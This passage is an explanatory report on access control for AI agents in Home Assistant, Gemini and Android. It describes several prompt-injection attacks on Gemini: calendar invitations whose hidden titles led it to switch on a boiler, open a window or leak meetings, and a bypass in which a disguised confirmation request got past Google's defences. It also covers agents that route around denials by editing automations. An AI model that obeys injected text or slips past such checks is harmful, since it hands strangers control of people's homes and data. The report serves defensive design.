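Finer rules on state items would not always solve the door-lock problem, because the actions an administrator can separate depend as much on how the device's designers described it as on the rule language. If a YANG model defined locking and unlocking as separate operations, RFC 8341 could permit one and deny the other. But if the model had a single writable node called `locked`, permission to update it would cover both true and false, because the rules don't take the new value into account. The policies of Fotiou and colleagues have the same limit.

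Network operators and households also differ in who can keep the rules correct. A network operator has staff who know what `eth3` is and can reuse one set of rules on hundreds of similar routers. But if an engineer moves a customer's cable to `eth5`, linkbot will keep annotating the wrong port until someone edits rule 3. A household has no such staff. Matter's four levels are crude, but a person can understand them, whereas seven ordered rules per agent would be unmanageable in a home. That coarseness seems acceptable for most lamps and sensors, but it is a problem for locks.

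Templates can reduce the work of writing policies. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) examines policies for message brokers, which pass data between devices that publish on named topics and programs that subscribe to them. In Amazon's AWS IoT Core, the broker can fill in parts of a policy from the attributes of the device that connects, so two devices can share one policy but publish on separate topics. Matter's entries have no comparable feature, so a home with thirty devices needs thirty lists.

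A router applies its access rules to the account that logs in. If an MCP server sits in front of the router and uses one account for everybody, the router cannot distinguish linkbot from any other agent or person behind that server, and the account needs enough rights for all of them. A Matter lock behind a hub such as Home Assistant has much the same problem, since it identifies the hub but not the agent. The seven rules confine linkbot only if it has its own login and cannot use anyone else's.

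## Home Assistant: giving an AI agent access to a house

Home Assistant is an open-source program that runs on a computer in the home and controls devices from many makers. Its users can connect an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through MCP. On a new installation, an agent connected to check one door lock can also open that lock, read the logs of the whole house and perform any other action Home Assistant offers. Users can limit this access by hiding devices or making a whole connection read-only, but they need community add-ons for finer control.

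Home Assistant divides a house into entities. An entity is one sensor or function, usually part of a device, so a door lock may have one entity for the lock itself and another for its battery.

### Connecting an agent

In the October release notes, *2026.10*, Nijhof (2026) announced that users could now connect an AI in one click. Before that, according to Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison à ChatGPT*, they had to install an integration (a component that links Home Assistant to a device or service), choose which functions to share and find the right address. The new procedure is easier, but it removes the step where users chose what to share.

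*Model Context Protocol*, Home Assistant's documentation for the server, describes how to connect an AI app. The user copies a URL from a settings page into the app and logs in to Home Assistant in a browser. The app can then use the tools available at that URL. Claude connects to Home Assistant from the cloud even when the user runs the desktop app, so Home Assistant has to be reachable from the internet.

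Claude asks for permission before it uses a tool, unless the user chooses to always allow that tool. This check is coarse because one of the tools, Call action, can perform any action in the house. A user who always allows Call action to avoid confirming changes to lamps also allows it to control the front door.

### Two sets of tools

The tools come in sets. The Device control set can read and control only the entities that the user has exposed to voice assistants. The Home Assistant set, which only administrators can use, manages the program itself. Its tools can read all entities, logs and history, list and reload integrations, and perform any action. Integrations can add more sets, as the one for KNX, a standard for wired building controls, already does.

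Users expose entities to each voice assistant, including Home Assistant's own, Assist, by ticking them in a list. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that this is meant to keep people from inadvertently operating locks and garage doors by voice. The tick covers both reading and control, so a user who exposes the back-door lock to let an agent see it also lets the agent open it. The list is also shared, so when a household exposes the garage door, as it must to open it by voice through Assist, every agent with Device control gets access to it too.

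Sources disagree about which devices are exposed to Assist by default. According to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, none are until the user exposes them. Linwood, in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, found that one of two door locks had been exposed by default, and a user with more than 6,000 entities complained in *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?* that every new device was exposed. Both are forum posts and may describe older versions. In a test after the October release, Clubic's *J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée*, Claude found no devices until the tester exposed three office lamps. That fits the official account, but the forum posts are still a reason for anyone with a smart lock to check the list of exposed devices before connecting an agent.

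### What a new installation grants

The settings page offers a main URL and a separate URL for each set of tools. On a new installation, Home Assistant applies these defaults to the main URL:

- It offers every set of tools, including sets that integrations add later.
- It accepts only administrator accounts.
- The read-only option is off.

Under these defaults, removing the lock from the exposed list does not hide it from the agent, because the Home Assistant set can still read all entities. Clubic reassured readers in October that an agent could reach only the devices they had permitted, but that is true only of Device control. The Home Assistant set may have been added or expanded after Clubic's article, in which case a household that accepted the defaults in October received the new tools without changing a setting.

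The set keeps growing. Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's own notes, lists new features for December that let AI tools add integrations, reorganize areas and devices, and inspect automations.

A server set up before these options existed keeps the sets its user had selected and does not start requiring an administrator account, except for the Home Assistant set, which always requires one. That requirement keeps a child or a guest from connecting an agent with full access, but it also means that any agent with full access uses an administrator's login.

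The read-only option removes every tool that isn't marked as read-only. This includes Call action, the tool for reloading an integration, and the Device control tools that operate devices. Such marks generally don't restrict anything in MCP, but this server uses them to decide which tools to offer. The protection therefore depends on tools being marked correctly, including those from other integrations.

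These options don't affect the separate URLs, which are never read-only. All the separate URLs except the one for Device control require an administrator account. A user can easily end up on the Device control URL. Clubic's tester logged in through a general address, but Claude reported that no MCP server was available, and the connection worked only with the Device control URL. A user who had turned on read-only and then switched to that URL would have lost the restriction, probably without noticing.

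### Is the back door locked?

Suppose someone wants an agent to report whether the back door is locked. The agent needs only permission to read the lock's state. The table shows what the agent could do under each setting.

| Setting | Can it report on the lock? | What else can it do? | Administrator account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main URL, new installation | Yes | Unlock the door, perform any other action, read all entities, logs and history | Required |
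| Main URL, all sets, read-only | Yes | Read all entities, logs and history | Required |
| Main URL, Device control only | If the lock is exposed | Lock and unlock it, read and control everything else on the exposed list | Required unless the user turns this off |
| Main URL, Device control only, read-only | If the lock is exposed | Read everything else on the exposed list | Required unless the user turns this off |
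| Device control's own URL | If the lock is exposed | Lock and unlock it, read and control everything else on the exposed list | Not required |
| The Home Assistant set's own URL | Yes | Unlock the door, perform any other action, read all entities, logs and history | Required |

Device control with read-only comes closest to the task. But read-only covers the whole connection, so the agent could not also switch off the kitchen lamp, and a household that wants both will be tempted to turn read-only off. The household could instead create a template entity, a virtual entity whose value Home Assistant works out from other entities. A template sensor that shows only whether the back door is locked can go on the exposed list in place of the lock. The agent can then read the sensor and control the lamp, but it has no tool that opens the door.

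Scripts allow something similar for commands, because Home Assistant turns each exposed script into a tool that a language model can call. If the household exposes a script that locks the back door but not the lock itself, the agent can lock the door but not unlock it. Neither SmartThings nor Matter offers this division. These workarounds restrict the agent only if it has Device control and nothing else, and someone has to build one for each device.

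Home Assistant's documentation describes no scopes for the login, so it is safer to assume that the read-only setting limits the tools on offer and not the account behind them. A chat app that can only call listed tools will stay within that limit, but a coding agent that can send its own web requests might use the login to get around it.

The agent is poorly suited to a slightly different request, telling the user when someone unlocks the door tonight. The server does not support MCP notifications, so the agent would have to keep checking the lock until morning. An ordinary Home Assistant automation can start when a door opens, without an agent.

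### Why the lock cannot tell the agent from the family

A Matter lock's access list cannot restrict the agent separately from other Home Assistant users, because the caller on the list is Home Assistant. When the agent calls a tool, Home Assistant checks the agent's login and then sends the lock a command under Home Assistant's certificate. The lock would receive the same command if a parent pressed a button on the dashboard.

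Reducing Home Assistant to the View privilege would stop the agent from unlocking the door, but it would also stop everyone else who unlocks it through Home Assistant. The lock therefore has to grant the hub whatever access the hub's most privileged user needs. The same problem arises with tokens when Home Assistant controls SmartThings devices. Samsung's servers receive one token for the whole household, so the separate permissions for reading device state and sending commands can't be used to give one caller less access than another.

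The hub has to apply the limits because only it can tell its callers apart. Selora Homes' *RBAC Selora AI and MCP* reaches this conclusion for an assistant that works with Home Assistant. The company currently blocks everyone from using commands such as opening locks, and it plans roles that range from read-only for children or guests to full access for parents. It wants to enforce these roles in its own MCP layer, because chat and MCP expose entities straight from Home Assistant and a determined user can bypass restrictions in a browser. The plan doesn't yet settle how to identify each member of the household. Google uses a simpler restriction. Its Home MCP server, which also gives agents access to device history, blocks them from unlocking doors, according to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*.

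Since November, Home Assistant has had an Action history, which, according to the release notes, shows each action with its targets, cause, user and accompanying data. This will identify an agent that has its own account. If the agent uses a parent's login, its actions will presumably appear under the parent's name. The history lists actions, so it will not help much with an agent that only reads.

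### Tokens that start with no permissions

Before the October release, people often connected agents with a long-lived access token, which carries the rights of the account that created it. Some software still works this way, including HA-MCP, an unofficial server with 87 tools, whose setup calls for an administrator's token.

One developer read complaints about giving agents such tokens and wrote an alternative, described in the forum post *Advanced Token Management (ATM)*. ATM is a custom integration with its own MCP server. Each ATM token starts with no permissions. The user then sets read, write or deny for a domain (all entities of one type, such as lights), a device or a single entity. Different agents can have different tokens, each with an expiry date and a rate limit. ATM logs every operation, and a kill switch disables all tokens at once.

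For the back door, the user would create a token that has read permission on the lock's entity and expires tomorrow, which is almost exactly what the task needs. A second permission on the same token could let the agent control the kitchen lamp. Write permission on the lock would still cover both locking and unlocking, because ATM sets permissions per entity, not per command.

Write permission on a whole domain can cover devices the user didn't have in mind. In Home Assistant's example, a main water valve appears as a switch, so a user who grants write permission on all switches, thinking of lamps and fans, also grants it on the valve.

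ATM also has ways to widen a token's access again. Pass-through mode gives a token effectively full access until the user turns it off, which they may forget to do. Optional tools let an agent edit automations and scripts. An agent that is denied access to a lock but can edit automations might write one that unlocks the door at midnight. Home Assistant would run it with its own authority, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. To prevent this, ATM would have to check what the new automation does as well as who is allowed to edit it. A cautious user would keep these tools disabled for any token that is denied access to a lock.

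The developer, a retired software engineer, stands behind the code and says that AI helped write it. Home Assistant does not audit community integrations, which run inside the program. Installing ATM to limit an agent's access therefore means trusting one person's code with the whole house.

### Four modes for each entity

ATM's permissions depend on the user knowing which devices are risky. The forum post *Mesa-core* presents a library that starts from a built-in assessment of risk. An MCP server that uses mesa-core passes it an entity and an action before acting. The library returns whether the action is allowed, needs the user's confirmation or is forbidden, along with the reason. Every entity has one of four modes: act freely, ask first, read-only or never.

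By default, the agent can control lights without asking, cannot access locks or alarm panels, and must ask first for everything else. These defaults stop it from unlocking the back door in households that never open the settings, which is probably most of them. But they are guesses based on entity type, so an electric door opener that appears as a switch would get "ask first", even though it opens a door just as a lock does.

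Users can add conditions, such as a cap on speaker volume after 10 p.m. or a ban on moving the blinds before sunrise. Neither Matter's access entries nor ATM's read and write permissions can express these conditions. Users can also describe an entity's purpose, how reversible its actions are and which automations it triggers. The agent can look up these descriptions before it acts.

When several rules apply, the most restrictive one wins, and mesa-core blocks whatever it cannot verify. Unlike in NETCONF, the order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, but exceptions are awkward to make. If a household has set "never" for all locks, setting the back door to read-only changes nothing. The household has to remove the general rule and write a "never" rule for each of the other locks.

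Mesa-core never contacts Home Assistant itself, so the MCP server has to check with mesa-core before every action and apply its decision. For "ask first", the server has to get confirmation from a person, because the mode would provide no protection if the agent could confirm its own actions. An agent that also holds a long-lived token for Home Assistant can bypass mesa-core.

ATM 2.0 was the first server to adopt the library. *Mesa-core* reports a test in which ATM 2.0 blocked 100% of actions on off-limits devices, while MCP servers without mesa-core blocked 10 to 16%. The results are on the GitHub site of sfox38, the account that also publishes mesa-core, so the developer was testing their own work. The announcement does not name the other servers or the model, give the number of actions tested, or define what counted as blocked.

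The gap is believable and not very surprising. A program that refuses every action on a list of devices should score 100% unless it has a bug, and servers with no such list have little basis for refusing. It matters a good deal whether the testers hid the forbidden devices from the other servers, as a careful user of Device control would. The figures also leave out how often ATM refused or delayed something the user wanted, so a server that blocked every request would also score 100%.

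### Hidden entities that show up elsewhere

An agent without access to a lock may still learn its state from other data. Entities have attributes, which are extra values that accompany the main one, and a group's attributes may name the doors in it. A virtual "house secure" sensor may take its value from the lock. Logs can be more explicit. Suppose a household denies an agent access to the back-door lock but lets it read the logs to find out why a hall lamp keeps coming on at night. If one line records that an automation ran at 23:40 because someone unlocked the back door, the agent learns what the household meant to withhold. It could pass this on to a stranger if it followed an instruction hidden in something it read.

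*Advanced Token Management (ATM)* describes two defences. ATM removes from its responses any reference to something the token cannot access, and it completely blocks certain entities that might leak personal data. The first defence should remove a log line that mentions a forbidden lock, but it is much less likely to hide the lock's activity when another device reveals it. For example, if an automation turns on the hall lamp whenever someone unlocks the back door, the lamp's history shows when the door was unlocked without mentioning the lock. To hide those times too, ATM would have to trace every automation and calculated sensor back to its source. A household can do this by hand for one or two locks, by looking up which automations and virtual sensors use them and denying the agent access to the results.

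Removing references can also hide information the agent needs. In this example, the agent's job was to find out why the lamp came on. Without the log line about the back door, it sees the lamp switch on at 23:40 for no apparent reason, and it may well advise the household to replace the switch.

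## The Gemini calendar attack: permissions that do harm in combination

Permissions that each look sensible can together reveal what a household meant to hide or give an outsider control of a device. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a stranger could switch on someone's boiler by sending them a calendar invitation. The victim had good reasons to let their assistant, Google's Gemini, read the calendar and control the boiler.

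### From an invitation to the boiler

Gemini's orchestrator, the model that talks to the user, planned the work and passed parts of it to separate agents for Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and the phone's own functions. Google had limited how these agents could affect each other. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and it saw only each agent's output.

The attacker needed the victim's email address and sent a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the calendar agent included the title in its answer, and the orchestrator treated the title as a request. Google's limits stopped the text from starting the home agent at once, so the boiler came on only after the victim's next message, which thanked Gemini for reading out the meetings.

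Besides the agent's own permissions, the attack relied on outsiders' permission to write to the user's calendar. Google Calendar can show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. Google warns that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which gives people a reason to avoid it. That setting also wouldn't stop an attack by a spouse, a boss or a former friend.

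### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

The boiler is one of 14 scenarios, which the researchers sorted into five classes and rated for risk:

| Class | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Altering one conversation | Offensive output (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Altering long-term memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Misusing the calendar agent's own tools | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
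| Starting another agent | Opening a window (critical), switching on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Starting another app | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

Another researcher had already demonstrated the disinformation scenario, and the worm is an extrapolation from the email leak. The researchers ran their experiments on their own accounts.

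"Invitation Is All You Need" adapts its risk ratings from a security standard for cars. A scenario's impact is its worst effect on money, daily operations, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the attacker's equipment and expertise. Most of the attacks average at least 2.5, and nearly every scenario reaches the 2.4 needed for "very likely", so the differences between risk ratings mostly reflect impact. Switching on the lights is rated high risk, which seems too high.

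According to the paper, 73% of the threats are high to critical, though only ten of the 14 it lists, or 71%, have that rating. Both figures describe the scenarios the researchers chose to examine, so they don't measure how likely a Gemini user was to be attacked.

### Harm without excess authority

Suppose a user asks Gemini to check when the last meeting ends and heat the house in time. The task needs permission to read the calendar and control the boiler. Even if the agent has only these two rights, and so no excess authority, a stranger can still gain access to the boiler. Removing either right would make the task impossible, whereas the SmartThings battery monitor would still have worked without its right to set door codes.

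Gemini also holds excess authority. According to Google's help page on home control, connecting Google Home gives Gemini access to every home and device on the account, including any the user adds later. Narrower permissions would reduce the number of devices a stranger could reach, and limits on arguments, such as a maximum temperature, would reduce the damage. But if the task needs the boiler, the stranger could still switch it on.

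Someone who reviews permissions one at a time will approve both of these. To catch the problem, they would have to review pairs, and an agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs. It helps to first identify which permissions let in outside text and which allow actions an outsider might want, so the reviewer can concentrate on agents that have both kinds.

### Leaking private data

An agent can leak private information when it has permission both to read that information and to write where an outsider can see. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) describes a test by the security company Miggo. A user with a malicious invitation in their calendar asked Gemini whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini summarized a day's private meetings, put the summary into a new event visible to the attacker, and told the user that the slot was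 free.

Reading and creating events are both ordinary calendar functions, so separating the calendar from other apps would not have prevented this leak. The attack was also hard to detect because, according to SecurityWeek, the instructions resembled ones any user might give. Google has since fixed the flaw.

In one test, Nassi and colleagues leaked the titles of six meetings by having Gemini open a web address that contained them. Opening a page sends its address to the server, even though it looks like reading. An agent with permission to open any web page can therefore send data to anyone who runs a website.

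### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) describes classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, removal of suspicious links, and user confirmation of risky actions. In its response to the paper, Google said it also required users to confirm potentially risky device control and actions that cross between apps. It called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had used them to operate appliances in a real home.

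Nassi and colleagues estimated that a similar set of defences would make the attacks "unlikely". With those defences, the six scores averaged 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". One more point on any score would have made the attacks "moderately likely" and returned the worst ones to high risk. The estimate assumed that an attacker would need doctoral-level skill in AI, a cluster of graphics processors and possibly months of preparation.

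In SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Yair describes how he had got past Google's new defences by August 2025 through trial and error. His old technique failed every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried it. But Gemini seemed to accept a "yes" from the user if its own last message had asked for permission. Yair made Gemini ask in a form that the user would not notice or understand, next to a harmless question. When the user answered yes to the harmless question, the window opened.

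This suggests that the estimate was too optimistic, although Google's defences were not exactly the ones the researchers had assessed. It also shows a weakness in letting the model ask for confirmation. The enforcement point should instead show the user the exact action it is about to allow and accept only an answer about that action.

On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that improved classifiers stopped Yair's attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique outside research.

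Google has kept adding protections. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan outside content before it reaches the model that plans the work. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send data to, and a separate agent is meant to ask for confirmation before high-impact actions. Gavish (2026) adds in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google manages confirmations and rules on combining tools from a central policy engine, which it can update faster than it can retrain a model. Google says that when Gemini in Workspace detects malicious content, Gemini warns the user and may leave out some or all of the material.

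Gemini also can't unlock doors or complete security actions that need a PIN. This restriction is cruder than the classifiers but probably more dependable, because it doesn't depend on detecting an attack. Google doesn't expect to eliminate prompt injection, and Gavish writes that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Rules that depend on history

The order of events matters in both the boiler attack and the meeting leak. It is safe enough for the agent to control the boiler before it has read a stranger's text, or to send data out before it has read anything private. In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a security system whose permissions can change depending on what the agent has already done.

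They start from the problem with fixed permissions. If an agent may read a sensitive file and may also send data over the internet, its owner has to treat the file as leaked, because nobody can predict what the model will do. A fixed policy must therefore forbid one or the other, even on days when the agent never opens the file. ClawLess can instead bar outgoing writes only after the agent has read the file. In simplified notation:

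*read(f)* ⇒ □ ¬*write(s)*

Here *f* is a sensitive file, *s* is an outgoing connection, and □ means "at every later moment". Once the agent has read *f*, it can never again write to *s*.

Suppose an agent is preparing a tax return, with its model running on the user's own computer:

| Event | What the agent tries to do | Sensitive file already read? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request this year's tax rates from a website | No | Allow |
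| 2 | Read a blank tax form | No | Allow |
| 3 | Read the user's payslips, a sensitive file | No | Allow and remember |
| 4 | Save the completed form on the computer | Yes | Allow |
| 5 | Send a request to another website | Yes | Refuse |

The system only has to track whether the agent has read the payslips. It refuses event 5 regardless of whether the request contains the user's salary or just asks for the tax office's opening hours. The agent could do all its research before reading the payslips, but it might not know what to look up until it has read them.

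The rule causes a bigger problem if the model runs in a provider's cloud. The agent sends its input to the model over an outgoing connection, so after event 3 it couldn't use the model to fill in the form. The owner would have to exempt the provider, which would then receive the payslips.

ClawLess enforces its policies by checking system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or send data. Lu and colleagues assume the agent will eventually become hostile, and the checks work even then. Another rule prevents scripts from holding more permissions than the agent that runs them, so the agent can't pass the payslips to a script that still has internet access. However, checks at this level can't easily tell apart commands sent over an encrypted connection. Reading the calendar and starting the boiler may both look like data going to Google, so a home would need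 the rule in the tools or the API. The paper doesn't measure how many attacks its design stops or how much useful work it blocks.

Nassi and colleagues suggest a similar rule for assistants. After a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant either may not start other agents or must ask the user first. This would have protected the boiler if the rule still applied when the user sent the next message. It would also interrupt the request to heat the house after the last meeting, because the agent has to read the calendar first. The extra question is a minor inconvenience if the user is there to answer it.

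### Labels that travel with information

A history rule treats everything the agent does after a sensitive read as suspect. Information-flow labels are more precise because they attach to individual pieces of data. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, credits Denning with showing that information-flow policies can be expressed as an ordered set of security classes and a rule about which class may flow to which.

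A simple version gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is private and one for whether an untrusted person could have influenced it. Anything made from several pieces gets the stricter value of each label. If the agent combines a private note with a stranger's invitation, the result is both private and untrusted. The enforcement point then stops private data from reaching outsiders and untrusted data from determining device commands.

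In the tax example, ordinary code could request the office's opening hours without using the payslips. The request would carry no private label, so the enforcement point would allow it even after event 3.

The advantage largely disappears when everything passes through one model. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced a given output, so a cautious system has to give the output the strictest labels on anything the model has read. Once the model reads an email from a stranger, every command it writes afterward is labeled untrusted, including those the user asked for. The labels then block about as much as a history rule.

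Developers can avoid some of this by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses actions. For the heating task, ordinary code could extract the end time of the last meeting and pass only that time to the model. A time such as 17:30 can't contain an instruction to open a window. A stranger could still make the boiler start at the wrong hour by sending an invitation to a fake meeting, but could do little else.

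Other useful tasks need an exception to the rules. If a user asks the agent to email their free times on Thursday to a colleague, the agent has to send private information to someone else. The user can approve each message, or someone can write a rule that lets the agent share free times but not meeting titles. Each exception takes work and weakens the protection, and a user who has to approve many harmless messages may stop reading them.

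### When a notification starts the agent

Yair's later attack used notifications instead of the calendar. On Android, Gemini could read out notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, text messages and other apps, so anyone who could send the user a message could get text to the model. Android has a separate permission for notification access. Granting it to an agent lets the agent read notifications, but also gives every possible sender a way to reach the agent's other permissions.

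In Yair's tests, the user was present and had asked Gemini to read the notifications. An agent that starts whenever a notification arrives would be more exposed to attack. Nassi and colleagues had warned of attacks on systems that run a model automatically on incoming data, as Apple's system does when it summarizes notifications. The sender also chooses when such an agent runs, and can pick an hour when the user is asleep and can't confirm anything.

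An attacker may also be able to create a lasting trigger. Yair got Gemini to schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages at 8 p.m. Each run could bring in new text from outside, so one successful attack would give the attacker another opportunity every evening.

One way to reduce this risk is to let an agent's permissions depend on what started it. A thermostat reading is only a number and can't carry an instruction, so it could start a run that can control the heating. A message from outside could start a run that sorts messages and drafts suggestions but can't operate devices or send anything. The user could then approve the suggestions in the morning. But some urgent messages would wait too long, such as a neighbour's report of water coming through the ceiling.

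### Permissions spread across several agents

Dividing permissions among several agents doesn't necessarily help. Gemini's calendar agent had no access to the boiler, but its output reached the orchestrator, which could use the home agent. Parisel offers a way to look for such chains before deployment.

The method draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It leaves out arrows whose estimated reach falls below a threshold that the organization chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is then its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. If *A(V)* is the set of V's permissions, then:

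*E(U)* = the union of *A(V)* for U itself and every V reachable from U

If the threshold is low enough, the calendar agent's effective autonomy includes the boiler. One could also add the sender of the invitation to the graph, since the calendar agent reads text the sender wrote. The boiler would then be within the sender's reach too.

Parisel looks for three harmful arrangements. In the first, an agent can both influence another agent and approve that agent's access. In the second, an agent can influence whichever agent approves its access. In the third, a chain of influence gives agents combined access to areas that company policy keeps apart, such as finance and production systems.

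In Parisel's example of the second arrangement, one agent submits evidence to a review queue, and another reads the queue and decides whether to release what the first agent requested. Both have sensible permissions, but the first agent, or someone who has injected instructions into it, can write the evidence to manipulate the decision.

The threshold depends on how far apart the agents' systems are in the organization. The requesting agent can write a finance report, and the deciding agent can read an engineering policy. Finance and engineering share a parent one level below the top of the company's hierarchy, which gives a distance of 2⁻³, or 1/8. Multiplying that by 1.75 for the data's sensitivity gives 0.21875. This equals the threshold in the example, so the method draws the arrow and reports the problem.

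The method can also miss a real risk. If the deciding agent lost its access to the engineering policy, every system involved would belong to finance, so the distance would fall to 1/32 and the result to about 0.055, well below the threshold. The method would then draw no arrow and give no warning, although the requesting agent could still manipulate the decision about its own access.

The method can also overestimate, because it counts every permission of every agent within reach, even those no one could trigger. Parisel, who illustrates the method with an invented company, therefore presents it as a way to find arrangements that deserve review. A lower threshold would catch the manipulated decision within finance, but it would also flag many harmless pairs of agents that someone would have to check.

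## Android: permissions for assistants that act through apps and settings

On an Android phone, an assistant such as Gemini can search a user's email by calling a function inside the email app. If an app offers no functions, the assistant may be able to tap through its screens instead. Google has recently given users more control over both methods, but the controls mostly apply to whole apps, so an assistant that can search a user's email can usually also use whatever else the email app offers. Access to the phone's own settings follows older rules, which give ordinary apps access to a few settings and reserve most of the rest for system software.

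### Functions inside other apps

AppFunctions, available since Android 16, lets assistants use apps' features. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* compares each app to an MCP server running on the phone. Connectors on Windows do a similar job. For example, the developer of a shopping-list app can write a function called `addItemsToShoppingList` and describe it in ordinary language. A Google library lists the app's functions in a file, and Android indexes them. The assistant searches the index, chooses a function and passes the arguments to Android, which checks the assistant's permission and has the app run the function.

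In one of Google's examples, a user asks the assistant to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant needs `searchEmails` in the email app and `addItemsToShoppingList` in the shopping app. If the email app also had functions to send, forward and delete messages, and the shopping app had functions to clear and share the list, the task would need only two of the seven functions.

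An assistant needs a permission named `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` to call functions in other apps. Android grants it only to authorized system assistants, and an ordinary app can call only its own functions. The permission doesn't distinguish between searching email and deleting it. Google also decides which apps Gemini works with, and developers have to submit theirs through the Connected Apps Platform. *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too* (Diaz, 2026) reported the platform's preview in October.

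Android makes two further checks, according to aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an unofficial guide to the source code. The assistant must be on a list of approved assistants, and it must have access to the particular app it is calling. Myren's *Add AppFunctionManager APIs regarding AppFunction access* added calls to Android's source code for managing this access. The call that changes access takes the names of an assistant and a target app, but has no argument for an individual function. The code was behind a switch, so released versions of Android may differ. If they work the same way, a user can keep the assistant out of the email app but can't let it search messages without also letting it delete them. In the recipe task, the assistant would then have access to five functions it doesn't need.

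A function's response can grant much narrower access, such as permission to open the data at one particular address, according to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*. Android Developers Blog (2026) describes Gemini asking Samsung's Gallery app for pictures of the user's cat. A gallery app could respond with permission to open only the matching photos, which would work much like the capabilities Hardy proposed.

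### Controls at different sizes

Android numbers the versions of its programming interface. Level 36 is Android 16, level 37 is Android 17, and 37.2 is a smaller update from 2026.

| Control | API level | Unit of control |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to run functions | 36 | All apps the assistant can see, subject to the check on each app |
| Disabling a function | 36 | One function, for every assistant |
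| Permission to search for functions | 37 | All apps the caller can see |
| Observing changes to functions | 37 | All apps the caller can see |
| User control of access | 37.2 | One app |

Disabling is the only control that applies to a single function. With the calls in Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, the email app's developer could turn off deletion and leave searching on, or add a switch to the app that lets users do so. But this affects every assistant, and the developer can't make an exception for one because, since Android 17, an app can no longer identify the assistant calling it. Google had already advised developers to treat all callers the same, to keep functions predictable. That advice is reasonable, but the email app's developer knows best which functions are risky, and now can't reserve them for an assistant that the user trusts more.

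The Kotlin version of *AppFunctionManager* includes a separate permission to search for functions, `DISCOVER_APP_FUNCTIONS`. It would suit a program that lists the functions an assistant could use without running any of them. An assistant that can run functions can also search for them.

Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026) lists the newest addition, user control, among the changes in 37.2. An app declares support for this control through a property. If it doesn't, Android gives the caller "always allow" access by default so that existing software keeps working. The documentation describes the property as support for user control "when invoking app functions", which suggests that the assistant, not the email app, has to add this support. Users can still restrict or block the access in system settings, but it stays fully open unless they do, which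 reverses the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A future Android version will ignore the property, presumably to end the exemption.

*Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that an August test version had a new "Agents" page in its privacy settings, still empty, for agents that can access information or act within apps. Android also keeps a history of assistants' calls. The columns that aospbooks lists include the assistant, the target app, the time and whether the call came from a user's request or a schedule, but not the function called. A user who sees that Gemini used the email app at 3 a.m. couldn't tell from those columns whether it searched for a message or deleted one. Administrators of employer-managed phones have a cruder control, which is to switch the whole system off, according to Bayton's *Android 17 enterprise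 features*.

An assistant can also ask Android to report when functions are added or altered, or when they become available or unavailable. These reports don't cover the data inside apps. If someone adds eggs to a shopping list, the assistant finds out only by calling a function that reads the list.

Even so, the reports can reveal what the user is doing, because some functions exist only while a particular screen is open. In Google's example, a notes app registers `getActiveNoteContent` when its note screen opens and removes it when the screen closes. An assistant that observes the app could probably work out when the user is looking at notes without reading the notes themselves. The documentation mentions no separate permission for observing, so users apparently can't turn off observing while leaving the assistant's other access on.

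### Settings, and an agent with root access

Android keeps most of its settings in three groups: System, Secure and Global. An ordinary app can read most of the public settings in all three without asking, and can subscribe to changes in them, but it can change public settings in the System group, such as brightness and screen timeout, only if the user turns on "Modify system settings" for it. The switch covers all of these settings together, so an app that only needs to dim the screen can also keep it lit for half an hour. Writing to the Secure and Global groups requires a permission that Android reserves for system software and developers' tools.

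In *PowerLens*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) built an agent that saves battery power by adjusting 18 parameters. The table covers all of them except refresh rate and dark mode.

| Parameters | Where Android controls them | What an app needs to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, screen timeout, auto-rotation | System settings | The user's "Modify system settings" switch |
| Media, notification, ringtone and alarm volume | Audio manager | Usually no approval from the user |
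| Automatic sync | Content resolver | An ordinary permission, without a dialog |
| Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, NFC, limit on background processes | Global settings | System privileges |
| Location mode | Secure settings | System privileges |
| Mobile data | Telephony manager | System privileges |
| Processor speed policy, active processor cores | Linux system files | Root access |

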